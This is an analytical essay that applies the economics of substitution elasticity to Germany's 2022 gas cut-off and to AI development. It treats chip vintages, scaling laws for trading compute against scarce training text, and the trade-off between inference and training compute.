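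Bachmann and colleagues forecast that output would fall by at most 3%. The largest loss they calculated was 2.3%, which they rounded up to allow for effects that their model left out. Losses can be this small even when gas is hard to replace. In the review's example, the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.05 for gas, which made up about 1% of German spending, and losing 20% of the gas lowers output by 2.7%.

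The actual σ can be estimated roughly from Germany's gas bill. The bill peaked at about 4% of national spending, whereas the CES formula implies it would have risen to about 41% if σ had been 0.05. For a country using 20% less gas, a 4% share implies a σ of about 0.14 and an output loss of around half a percent. This σ covers everything people did to save gas, including importing goods that take a lot of gas to make. The estimate is imprecise because prices in 2022 partly reflected fear of worse shortages, and public appeals persuaded some people to save gas before their own bills went up.

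The cut-off removed supplies equal to 41% of Germany's earlier consumption. Extra imports from Norway, the United States and other suppliers covered 33 percentage points of that loss, and lower consumption freed another 20 points, which left about 10 points for refilling storage. Households and small businesses used 17% less gas. Mild weather explains less than 13% of the country's gas savings in 2022.

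Some of the adjustment required changing equipment, but not always replacing it. At least one glassmaker converted its furnaces from gas to oil, which the strict putty-clay model rules out. BASF made less ammonia in Germany and more at its plants abroad, including in the United States, where gas was cheaper. Output fell by close to 20% in energy-intensive industries such as chemicals and paper, but only slightly in other industries. The losses did not cascade down the supply chain as feared, because manufacturers could import what German plants no longer made.

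Moll and colleagues explain this with a result Hendrik Houthakker published in 1955. Even if every firm has a σ of zero, the economy as a whole can have a σ of 1, because production moves from firms that need a lot of the scarce input to firms that need little.

Power stations were the main disappointment. In August 2022, economists including Moll predicted that they would save 45% of their gas, but they saved 2%. Burning less gas required more electricity from other sources, but that year France's nuclear plants produced unusually little and a drought reduced hydroelectric power. Even a country with equipment that runs on something else can be unable to use it if the alternative is also scarce.

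Government policy also helped. The state gave households a credit based on 80% of their past gas consumption, whatever they used that winter. In the review's example, the state wants to lower the price of most of a household's gas from the market rate of 25 cents per kilowatt-hour to 12 cents. With a simple price cap, households would save only 12 cents for each kilowatt-hour they cut, whereas with the credit they saved the full 25. Hassan (2023), in *Discussion of The Power of Substitution*, agrees that events bore out the forecast, but stresses that such forecasts assume governments leave price signals intact, and that there are plenty of examples of bad policy.

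The review covers little more than a year, so it can't show whether the lost chemical production will return. The review also acknowledges that the original model left out the fall in consumer spending that high energy prices cause, and it offers no good estimate of the size of that fall in this case. Still, the outcome is strong evidence against a σ of zero for a whole economy, even in the first winter.

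### Vintages of AI hardware

The designer of an AI chip chooses how much memory to combine with a given amount of arithmetic, and the owner can't change it afterwards. Nvidia's H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, while the later H200, which does arithmetic at the same speed, has 141. An H100 owner who runs short of memory has to buy another chip. The circuits also determine which number formats a chip can process at full speed, so an older chip may gain little from software that uses shorter numbers.

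Data centres are even harder to change. A cabinet of Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips can draw around 120 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling. A hall designed for air-cooled cabinets of 10 or 20 kilowatts can't house one without major building work.

Trained models, like fired clay, are also hard to reshape. A developer chooses the number of parameters before training, and that number largely determines how much arithmetic the model needs for each word it produces. Developers can compress a finished model somewhat, but getting one of a very different size usually means training again, which takes more compute.

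As in Germany, the whole system can be more flexible than a single plant. A company with several generations of chips can train its largest models on the newest and run small models on the oldest to answer simple questions. Its fleet can therefore have a higher σ than any one chip, provided it has work to suit each kind.

How quickly the fleet changes depends on how long chips stay in service and how fast the total grows. Company accounts give some indication of service life. At the start of 2025, Meta lengthened the assumed life of most of its servers to five and a half years, while Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its own from six years to five, citing the pace of progress in AI. These are accounting estimates, and a company may replace a chip sooner or keep running it after its book value reaches zero.

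The next table shows what share of AI computing capacity still comes from chips installed before a given date, assuming that owners retire a sixth of their existing capacity each year. Growth of 3.3-fold a year is roughly the recent pace. The last row repeats the earlier example of ordinary equipment.

| Growth in total capacity | Old share after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time until old share is half |
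|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold a year | 25% | 6% | 2% | 6 months |
| 2-fold a year | 42% | 17% | 7% | 9 months |
| 30% a year | 64% | 41% | 26% | 1.6 years |
| none | 83% | 69% | 58% | 3.8 years |
| ordinary equipment, 7% replaced, no growth | 93% | 86% | 80% | 9.6 years |

At the recent pace of growth in compute, AI developers could change the make-up of their hardware more in one year than the owners of ordinary equipment do in ten. Nearly all of that speed comes from this growth. Without it, old chips would still provide more than half of capacity after three years. Cunningham and colleagues warn that power, capital or the growth of the wider economy may eventually limit the growth of compute, which would also slow this turnover.

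A shortage of chips differs from a shortage of oil because developers need the scarce item itself to change their equipment. When oil was scarce, carmakers could still build economical cars, and drivers escaped the high price by buying them. A shortage of new chips also gives developers reason to keep old ones longer, so fewer leave service each year. For both reasons, turnover slows just when a different mix of hardware would be most useful.

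A shortage of power, by contrast, gives owners a reason to replace old chips even if they work perfectly. The H100 does about three times as much arithmetic as its predecessor, the A100, for less than twice the power. In a data centre with no spare power, every A100 uses electricity that could do more computing in a newer chip. Boucekkine and colleagues find that energy use in general responds more strongly to prices in the short run when new equipment improves faster. Rapid progress in chips should therefore help developers adapt to scarce power, as long as they can buy the new chips.

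## Compute in place of training data

A developer who runs short of text can use extra compute to train a larger model on the text available, train on the same text several times, or generate more text with another model. How much data each option saves depends on how a model's error falls as the model and its training data grow, which researchers have measured in hundreds of training runs.

### The scaling law

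Language models learn by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Their error, or loss, is low when they give a high probability to the token that actually follows. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens of text. They fitted this scaling law to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

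L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that no model can avoid, because text is never fully predictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from limited model size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited data.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the published numbers were wrong. They recovered 240 of the results from the colours of the dots in one of Hoffmann's plots and fitted the formula again. The original fitting program had stopped too early. Its formula implied that the cheapest mix was about 70 tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann's team had used 20 for their own large model, Chinchilla. The corrected formula agrees with 20:

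L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also supports the original advice on how to divide compute between model size and data.

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations, because each token requires roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, therefore took about 6 × 10^23 operations. The corrected formula gives it a loss of 1.97, of which its limited size and limited data each account for about 0.08.

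### The scaling law as a production function

The two exponents in the corrected formula are nearly equal. If both equal a, the formula can be rearranged as

(L − E)^(−1/a) = [A·N^(−a) + B·D^(−a)]^(−1/a)

The right-hand side is the CES formula with ρ = −a, apart from a constant factor. The left-hand side is a measure of output that rises as the loss falls. Since σ = 1/(1 − ρ), the elasticity of substitution between model size and data is

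σ = 1/(1 + a)

With a = 0.36, σ is about 0.74, so model size and data are complements. Any other measure of output that rises as the loss falls would give the same σ, because σ depends only on which mixes of the two give the same output.

Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, derive the same expression and get 0.76 from Hoffmann's original exponents, then assume fixed proportions (σ = 0) to simplify the rest of their analysis. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) also treats the scaling law as a CES function with σ below 1, but its two inputs are compute and data. Its σ is a different quantity because compute, 6ND, already includes the data, D.

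### What it costs to use less data

Under the 6ND rule, making the model 1% larger takes as much extra compute as adding 1% more data. Reaching a given loss therefore takes the least compute when 1% more of either would lower the loss by the same amount. If model size and data have the same exponent in the scaling law, limited size and limited data then contribute equally to the loss.

Suppose a developer starts from this mix, loses part of the data and wants the same loss as before. If n and d are the new model size and the new amount of data as multiples of the old, then

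n^(−a) + d^(−a) = 2

and training compute changes by a factor of n × d. The table gives the results for a = 0.36. They are original arithmetic from the formula, not measurements.

| Data, compared with before | Model size needed | Training compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2.5 times | 1.26 times |
| 1/3 | 6.3 times | 2.1 times |
| 1/4 | 18 times | 4.5 times |
| 1/5 | 71 times | 14 times |
| 1/6 | 710 times | 120 times |
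| 1/6.9 or less | impossible | impossible |

Making up for a 10% cut in data takes only 0.4% more compute, because the starting mix of data and model size was chosen as though data were unlimited. Near that mix, replacing a little data with a slightly larger model barely changes the compute needed. Training on a quarter of the data increases training compute by about as much as a year of growth at the fourfold to fivefold rate mentioned earlier. The model is also 18 times larger, so each answer takes about 18 times as much inference compute.

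If the data is cut to less than about 1/6.9 of the original amount, no model is large enough to make up for it, because the shortage of data alone then causes more loss than small model size and limited data together did at the start.

This floor depends heavily on the exponent. Hao and Merrill list 2026 fits for three newer model families, with exponents between 0.18 and 0.25. These exponents raise σ only to between 0.81 and 0.83, but they lower the floor from about a seventh of the data to between an eighteenth and a thirty-sixth. As with the ceilings in the opening section, a difference in σ that looks like measurement error changes the limit severalfold.

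The formula may also have the wrong form. It adds the loss from small model size to the loss from limited data, so a shortage of data should hurt small and large models equally. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, tested this with five model sizes, 100 million to 400 million tokens of text, and as many passes over the text as helped, and found that having less data hurt larger models more. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a formula in which the effects of size and data interact. On one large set of training runs, this formula reduced the error in predicting the loss of larger models by about two thirds. If scarce data does hurt larger models more, σ is not constant, and extra parameters replace less data than the table suggests.

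### Going through the same text again

The scaling law assumes that a model sees every token once. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues studied repetition in 2023 with about 400 training runs, on models of up to 9 billion parameters. They assumed that each further pass over the text, called an epoch, is worth less than the one before. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, give their formula as

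effective data = U × [1 + R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*))]

U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a constant that Muennighoff's team estimated at about 15.4. With that value, four passes over the same text are equivalent to one pass over 3.7 times as much fresh text, and no number of passes can raise that multiple above 16.4. A survey, *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026), gives the penalty for four passes as about 0.5% of the loss.

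If this formula is right, repeating data greatly lowers the minimum amount needed. A developer with a quarter of the data could match the original loss with about 8% more compute by going through it four times, whereas a single pass would take 4.5 times the original compute. With a tenth of the data, matching the loss is impossible in a single pass but would take only about 1.5 times the original compute with 16 passes.

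Later experiments with heavy repetition gave less encouraging results. A model trained on the same text too many times overfits. It memorises the text instead of learning patterns that help with new text, and its loss on new text rises. The 2023 formula can't represent this rise, and Muennighoff's team left most of the overfitted runs out of the data they fitted it to.

Lovelace and colleagues trained models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters for up to 16 passes over the data and added an overfitting penalty to the scaling law. The penalty was larger for larger models and smaller datasets, and it grew faster than the number of passes. They then tested the model size and number of passes that each formula predicts to be best for 500 million tokens of text and a budget of 2 × 10^19 operations. These were 950 million parameters and seven passes for the 2023 formula, and 2.2 billion parameters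 and three passes for theirs. The larger model predicted new text clearly better, with a perplexity (a measure of error derived from the loss) of 17.7 against 19.3.

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, keep Muennighoff's formula but let R* vary. In their runs on models of 14 million to 600 million parameters, R* fell as models grew and as the amount of text per parameter rose. A constant R* fitted the results about 40% worse. The next table uses their rounded estimates for models with 20 unique tokens per parameter to show how many passes' worth of fresh text the repeated text replaces.

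| Passes over the text | 2023 formula | 2026 fit, 14 million parameters | 2026 fit, 600 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.7 | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| 16 | 10.6 | 11.3 | 4.9 |
| no limit | 16.4 | 19.6 | 5.0 |

For a model of 70 billion parameters, more than a hundred times the size of the largest one tested, the same fit implies that repetition can't even double the effective data. Extrapolating this far is risky: when Qin and colleagues fitted their formula to their two smallest model sizes and predicted the others, the typical error was about 8% of the loss. The trend is still a problem for developers short of data. Repetition becomes less useful as the model grows, so they can't simply multiply the savings from enlarging the model by those from repeating data.

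The common advice that four passes over the same data are nearly as good as training on new data has held up so far. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (October 2026) still reports this as the finding for Muennighoff's models and data. Qin and colleagues' extrapolation supports four passes for a model of about 3 billion parameters with 20 tokens per parameter, and fewer for larger models or larger datasets.

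### Regularisation and ensembles

Developers can regularise a model to discourage it from overfitting, or fitting its training text too closely. A common method is weight decay, which pulls all the parameters towards zero throughout training. Lovelace and colleagues found that ten times the usual weight decay reduced their overfitting penalty by about 70%.

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how far such methods could go with unlimited compute but only 200 million tokens of web text. With ordinary settings, adding parameters and passes over the data lowered the loss to 3.75 at best. With the best weight decay, which for their largest models was more than 30 times the usual value, the loss kept falling as the models grew. They extrapolated that it would approach 3.43 for an infinitely large model.

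Ensembles lowered the loss further. An ensemble is a group of models trained separately on the same text, whose predictions are averaged. Each model learns somewhat different patterns, so together they capture more of what is in the text. With infinitely many, infinitely large models, the estimated loss was 3.17.

Kim and colleagues express these results as data savings by estimating how many tokens the ordinary recipe would need to reach the same loss. In the limit, strong regularisation reduces the data needed by a factor of 2.29, and combining it with ensembles reduces it by a factor of 5.17. These figures depend on several layers of extrapolation. Among the models they trained, the best single model achieved a factor of 2.09, and the best ensemble, of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, achieved 3.75. The ordinary recipe already allows repeated data and larger models, so these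 savings are in addition to the gains from those methods.

If each of the five models made 16 passes over the text, as the team's rule for setting up ensembles implies, training the ensemble took about 1.3 × 10^20 operations. Training a model with 20 tokens per parameter on one pass through the same text takes about 1.2 × 10^16, or roughly 11,000 times less. That model would have a much higher loss, so the ratio doesn't compare compute at equal quality, but it shows how much compute went into getting more out of a small text.

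Much of an ensemble's benefit can be kept in a single model, which takes less compute to run. Kim and colleagues had eight models of 300 million parameters generate text, then trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of that text and the original training text. The new model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement.

The most striking figure is a 17.5-fold saving in data from giving an existing model of 3 billion parameters extra training on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, against 39.2% for one model trained on the full 73 billion. But the model trained on all the data used its developers' original settings. On the small dataset, better settings and repeating the data raised the score from 30.6% to 35.8% without an ensemble. Part of the 17.5-fold saving therefore comes from comparing well-tuned training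 with poorly tuned training.

Results from 2026 add modestly to these savings. Xu and colleagues trained their models on both the original text and copies with random tokens hidden, which makes memorising harder. In models already trained with strong weight decay, this improved the loss by as much as having 1.3 times the data would have. Each training step needed more compute because the model had to process both versions.

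*q0* (2026) reports that models trained on 100 million tokens matched the test scores of reference models trained on 14 to 16 times as much data. However, its baseline already matched reference models trained on 12 times as much, so the new methods account for a factor of only about 1.2 to 1.3. Test scores also hardly rise with more data in this range. The reference models averaged 64.3% at both 1 billion and 1.2 billion tokens, so a small difference in score can look like a large saving of data.

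Nobody has shown that savings of this size hold for the largest models. Kim and colleagues repeated their experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens and found similar savings throughout, which is encouraging, but leading developers train on roughly ten thousand times as much text.

### Rephrased text

A model can also rewrite existing documents, for example by turning an encyclopedia article into questions and answers. The new version contains much the same information in different words, so a model has less to memorise word for word.

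Qin and colleagues compared rephrasing documents with repeating them. They had a model of 1.7 billion parameters rewrite each document up to 16 times as questions, tables and similar formats. At 20 tokens per parameter, rephrasing saved more data than repetition for models with fewer than about 50 million parameters, while repetition saved more for models above about 190 million. Extrapolating, they expect rephrasing to be ineffective for models of 7 billion parameters or more.

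Other studies found larger benefits. Qin and colleagues cite one from 2024 in which rephrased web pages made training about three times faster, and one from 2025 in which a mixture with about 30% rephrased text made it five to ten times faster. These figures measure how quickly a model reaches a given loss, so they show more directly that rephrasing saves compute than that it saves scarce text.

In 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI tested rephrasing on an early version of Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters. The model answered about 24% of a set of factual questions correctly after ten passes over the original text, and about 29% after one pass over ten different rephrasings. This doesn't strictly contradict Qin and colleagues, who measured the loss on ordinary text, but it makes me doubt that their extrapolation covers every use of rephrasing.

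Most of these experiments make up for scarce data with an already trained model as well as with compute. That model, which rewrites the documents, has learned from trillions of tokens, so its versions may contain knowledge that the originals lack. Qin and colleagues also leave the compute used for rewriting out of their figures. Replacing scarce text with rephrased text therefore takes more data and compute than it appears to, especially for a developer who has no such model to start with.

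### Practice on tasks with checkable answers

Reinforcement learning can improve a model without new text to imitate. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each answer, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. The developer needs problems and a way to check the answers, but not written solutions.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that this method alone raised the share of problems a model solved on its first attempt in a mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71%. Later that year Yiping Wang and colleagues trained a small model specialized in mathematics repeatedly on a single problem. Its score on a standard test rose from 36% to 73.6%, the same as after training on about 1,200 problems.

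Taken literally, that is a thousandfold reduction in data. But Rulin Shao and colleagues then trained a closely related model with random rewards, which carry no information about the right answer, and its score still rose by about 21 percentage points, compared with 29 with correct rewards. Much of the improvement in these models must therefore come from drawing out abilities they had already learned from text. The large reductions apply to the final stage of training and depend on the data used earlier.

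The scaling law does not show how much compute would replace a given amount of data in this kind of training, because it measures how well a model predicts human text, while reinforcement learning trains a model to solve problems. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) use a scaling law to predict strongly diminishing returns to compute, but they are unsure whether this holds for models that learn through reinforcement or from their own synthetic data. In mathematics and programming, where a program can easily check answers, compute could replace far more data than the table of costs suggests. It is less clear what could check answers in history or law.

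### Does synthetic data add anything?

Critics object that training on a model's output makes later models worse. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of models, each on text written by the one before. Rare facts and unusual phrasing disappeared first, and after several generations the output was largely nonsense, a decline the researchers called model collapse.

The main reply is that developers can keep the original text. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in 2024 that errors stop accumulating if synthetic text is added to the real text instead of replacing it. Kim and colleagues think that work is too cautious about the benefits of synthetic text. They had a 300-million-parameter model write text, mixed this with the original 200 million tokens, and trained a new model of the same size on the mixture. The new model was clearly better than the first. Careless training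 can still cause collapse, but developers can avoid it by keeping enough human text. That is harder when they collect new text from a web full of unlabelled AI output.

A model can't put more information about the world into its output than it got from its training data. This is a deeper objection, but it matters less than it seems to, because ordinary training uses only part of the information in a text. Extra compute let the new model in Kim and colleagues' experiment learn more from the same 200 million tokens. It had no outside source of facts, yet it matched the loss they had estimated for an infinitely large model trained on the original text alone.

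The objection does imply a limit. Once a model has learned everything it can from a text, having the same model rewrite that text again won't help. New information has to come from somewhere else, such as a better-informed model, an experiment or a program that checks answers. A check that only marks answers right or wrong provides at most one bit of information per attempt, so learning a long list of unfamiliar facts this way would take an enormous number of attempts.

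### Whether text is running out

The best-known estimate, published in 2024 by Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI, puts the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. This figure already allows for low-quality text and for the benefit of repetition, so multiplying it by four for repeated passes would count that benefit twice. The researchers expected developers to use up the stock between 2026 and 2032. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that web text grows by only 3% a year, far more slowly than training compute.

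The largest training datasets with published sizes were still well below 300 trillion tokens in 2025. Meta used about 15 trillion for Llama 3 in 2024, and Alibaba used about 36 trillion for Qwen3 in 2025, some of it synthetic. Most leading companies no longer publish these figures, so the largest datasets now in use may be considerably bigger.

Under the scaling law, a training run of 10^27 operations needs roughly 58 trillion tokens, at 20 tokens per parameter. But *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* points out that developers rarely stop at that ratio, because a smaller model trained on more text is cheaper to run. At 100 tokens per parameter, the same run needs about 130 trillion. A run would reach the limit of 300 trillion tokens at about 2.7 × 10^28 operations with the lower ratio and 5.4 × 10^27 with the higher one. Training small models for longer therefore brings the limit closer by more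 than a year, at recent rates of growth in compute.

Developers' behaviour weakly suggests that text hasn't been a hard limit so far. In Hao and Merrill's model, a company that has run out of data should spend less on training when chips become cheaper, because extra compute is useless without more text. Training compute has grown rapidly, which would make no commercial sense if developers had run out of text. But this conclusion relies on the model's assumption that compute and data are needed in fixed proportions. With a σ of 0.74, and with repetition, rephrasing and reinforcement learning available, a company short of text could still have good reasons to buy more compute.

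Lovelace and colleagues argue that good data is already scarcer than compute. They note that developers filter web text aggressively and repeat the best of it, which they would have no reason to do if good text were plentiful. The shortage is worst in mathematics, programming and languages with little written material, where the available datasets can be orders of magnitude smaller than developers could use. Answers in mathematics and programming are the easiest to check, so compute can make up for much of the shortage in those fields. Developers have no equally good remedy for languages with little written material.

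## Inference compute in place of training compute

A developer who lacks the text or compute to train a larger model can have an existing model do more work on each question. Generating ten times as much output takes roughly ten times the inference compute, whether the model writes one long answer or ten short ones. How far inference compute can replace training compute depends on how much training the extra work saves and which questions it helps with.

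### How a model uses more computation on an answer

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) distinguishes sequential methods from parallel ones. In a sequential method, the model reasons at length before it answers. It writes out intermediate steps, looks for mistakes and corrects them, and each step can use everything written before it.

In a parallel method, the model answers the same question many times, and then one answer has to be chosen. The simplest way to choose is a majority vote, which works if the right answer is more common than any particular wrong one. If a model gives the right answer in 30% of its attempts but the same wrong answer in 50%, more attempts make the vote more likely to pick the wrong answer.

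The alternative is a checker, such as a program that runs tests on computer code or a second model trained to score answers. With a perfect checker, a single right answer is enough. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 10% after 10 attempts, 63% after 100 and almost 100% after 1,000. If the chance per attempt is 0.1%, reaching each of these levels takes about ten times as many attempts.

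Search combines the two approaches. The model writes several possible first steps, a checker scores them, and the model continues only from the best ones.

Game-playing programs used search long before language models did. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue examined over a hundred million positions per second in the 1990s. In 2017 DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 when it searched ahead, but only 3,055 when it played the first move its network suggested. According to Ellis-Mohr and colleagues, developers applied these methods to language models later because early models wrote too poorly for extra attempts to help much and could not reason coherently at length, and because users expected instant replies.

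### Early exchange rates

In 2021 Andy Jones measured the trade-off between training and inference compute in Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. A program with ten times the training compute needed about a fifteenth of the inference compute to play equally well. At that rate, a program with a hundredth of the training compute would need about 225 times the inference compute. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, uses a rougher figure of 1,000 times, which he attributes to both Jones and Epoch AI.

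Villalobos and Atkinson's *Trading off compute in training and inference* (2023) compares several techniques, including step-by-step reasoning and pruning, which removes parameters from a finished model. They decline to give a precise general rate because techniques and tasks vary so much, but expect each technique to save about a factor of ten, in a passage quoted in Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* gives their rate as 10 to 100 times the inference compute for a tenth of the training compute.

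MIRI checks this rate against GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. A model trained with 10^24 operations needed 1.6 million tokens to reach the score that a model trained with 10^25 operations reached with 111,300. That is 14 times as many tokens, but each token probably took less compute. If both developers had used the usual ratio of data to parameters, the first model would have had about a third as many parameters and used only about 4.5 times as much inference compute. A single comparison isn't enough to establish the rate.

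If a tenfold cut in training compute always requires the same multiple of inference compute to keep performance constant, the elasticity of substitution (σ) between the two is 1. Gundlach and colleagues interpret Villalobos and Atkinson this way, and assume that doubling training compute while halving inference compute leaves performance unchanged. But the rate is constant only over a limited range. If each technique cuts training compute by about a factor of ten and then stops working, σ is near 1 within that range and falls towards zero beyond it.

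Developers also trade in the other direction, training a smaller model on more text to reduce inference compute. The earlier figures for using less data apply here too, with model size and data swapped. Halving the model's size takes 1.26 times the training compute and halves the inference compute per token. This is worthwhile for a popular product, and Meta trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, or about 290 per parameter. Cutting the size to a quarter takes 4.5 times the training compute, so the trade soon becomes less favorable.

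### A budget rule

In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) compared a small model that did extra work on each question with a model about 14 times larger that answered at once. They first worked out how much extra inference the small model could use for the same total compute as the larger one.

Suppose the small model has N parameters, learns from D tokens and writes T tokens in answers over its working life. Training takes 6ND operations, as before, and answering takes only 2NT, because the parameters no longer change. A model M times larger, trained on the same data and writing the same number of tokens, needs M times as much of both. If the small model instead uses k times its usual inference compute, the two totals are equal when

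6ND + k·2NT = M·(6ND + 2NT)

Dividing by 2NT and solving for k gives

k = M + 3(M − 1)·(D/T)

The first term is the compute the larger model would have used to produce the answers. The second is the training compute the developer saves by not building the larger model, spread over all the answers. The table shows k for M = 14, including the three cases Snell and colleagues tested.

| Training tokens per inference token (D/T) | Inference compute the small model may use |
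|---|---|
| 0.045 (tested) | 16 times |
| 0.1 | 18 times |
| 1 | 53 times |
| 1.3 (tested) | 63 times |
| 6.3 (tested) | 258 times |
| 10 | 404 times |

A model that answers few questions can use hundreds of times as much compute on each, but a heavily used model can use little more than 14 times as much, because the compute saved in training is small compared with the total used for its answers.

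The experiment used versions of Google's PaLM 2 and 500 school competition problems from the MATH dataset. The researchers trained one version to revise its own answers and another to score each step of a solution. They sorted the problems into five difficulty levels by how often the small model solved each in 2,048 attempts, then chose the best method for each level. Repeated revision worked best on easy problems, while hard ones needed a mixture of revision and fresh attempts. Choosing the method by difficulty matched the results of ordinary repeated sampling with as little as a quarter of the compute.

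The small model generally did better on the three easier levels, and sometimes on the fourth, especially when there were few questions to answer. The larger model did better on the hard problems, and its advantage grew with the number of questions. At the hardest level, extra inference compute barely helped the small model.

The comparison favours the small model in several ways. The larger model gave only one answer to each problem, although more attempts might have improved its results too. Snell and colleagues did not increase its training data, even though a larger model makes better use of additional data. They also left out the compute used to estimate difficulty, which took far more attempts per problem than the methods they were comparing. A developer would need a method that uses less compute to tell easy questions from hard ones.

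### Training a model for many attempts

Snell and colleagues started from finished models. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, ask which model to train in the first place if it will try each question many times. Their "Train-to-Test" scaling laws choose the number of parameters N, training tokens D and attempts k together, within two budgets:

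6ND ≤ training compute, and 2Nk ≤ inference compute per token of output

A smaller model can make more attempts within the same inference budget. It can also learn from more data within the same training budget. The first of their two formulas adds a term for the number of attempts to the usual scaling law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

The second formula estimates how the chance of a right answer varies among questions, then calculates the share of questions the model answers correctly at least once in k attempts. The team fitted both formulas to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters.

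Both formulas favour much smaller models, trained on far more data than the usual 20 tokens per parameter. The team trained 21 such models to check this. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best of them, with 37 million parameters, was right at least once for 49.9% of the passages, compared with 27.3% for the best conventionally trained model, which had 455 million parameters. The stated budgets imply that the small model was trained on about 115 billion tokens, or 3,100 per parameter, and made 27 attempts per passage, while the larger one was trained on about 9 billion tokens and made two attempts.

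Small models trained this way scored higher on all eight tests, but some of the differences mean little. On one set of science questions, the scores were 0.14% and 0.07%. A model also gets credit if any of its attempts is right, which assumes a perfect checker that can pick out the right one.

The advantage remained after fine-tuning on three of the tests. On a set of school science questions, for example, an 84-million-parameter model scored 66.8%, against 57.6% for the best conventional model, which had 347 million parameters. The best ratio of data to parameters became less extreme, probably because models trained on so much text are harder to fine-tune. Roberts and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning on example answers, so it is unknown whether the result holds for models trained to reason by reinforcement learning. It is also unknown whether it holds for models with more than a billion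 parameters.

The two formulas give different results for unlimited attempts. In the first, only the last term shrinks as k grows, so the limits from model size and data remain. In the second, the model eventually answers every question correctly. The first predicted the performance of the 21 new models better, with an average error of 2.8% against 8.4%, but an experiment with a few dozen attempts can't show what happens after a million.

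A developer who is short of data also gains little from this recipe. In the example above, the small model needed 12 times as much text as the larger one for the same training compute.

### Reasoning models since 2024

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to write long chains of reasoning before answering. OpenAI's chart showed o1's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rising from roughly 20% to 80% with about 100 times the inference compute. The compute axis was logarithmic, so each further gain of the same size required multiplying compute by the same factor. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, Ord points out that simple repeated sampling produces similar curves, so the chart alone can't show how much better o1's reasoning was than brute force.

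In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord tried to separate the effect of longer reasoning from that of reinforcement learning itself. He compared Anthropic's reasoning model Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the earlier model he assumes it was built on. He first estimated how much better the new model was when both wrote answers of equal length, then how much it gained by writing up to 30 times as much.

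| Test | Gain at equal length | Further gain from longer reasoning | Share due to longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest MATH problems | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Practice AIME problems | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The earlier model couldn't have made these gains just by writing more, because its successor learned to use a long chain of reasoning through reinforcement learning. The gains in the second column therefore needed both the training and the inference. Ord estimates that this training added only about 1% to the total training compute of the first reasoning models, while their long answers multiplied the compute needed to use them.

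Developers could then improve their products without a larger initial training run. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was OpenAI's largest model at the time and answered without long reasoning. In OpenAI's tests, it scored 36.7% on AIME, while o3-mini, a much cheaper reasoning model, scored 87.3%. Epoch AI later estimated that GPT-5, released in August 2025, had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI charged $10 per million tokens of GPT-5's output, compared with $150 for GPT-4.5.

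GPT-5 is good evidence that a company can release a better model without using more training compute. It doesn't show how much training compute a given amount of inference compute can replace, because OpenAI had also improved its algorithms and its reinforcement learning. Epoch AI saw the fall in training compute as temporary and expected OpenAI to use more for GPT-6.

### Whether the inference bill persists

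A company trains a model once but pays for inference every time someone uses it, so Ord argues that inference is an expensive replacement for training. More reinforcement learning seems even less promising to him. In OpenAI's charts for o1, 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised the AIME score only from about 33% to 66%, so a rise from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times as much pre-training compute as the one before. Combining his exchange rates between the types of compute, Ord estimates that an equal step would take 1,000 times the inference compute or a million times the reinforcement learning.

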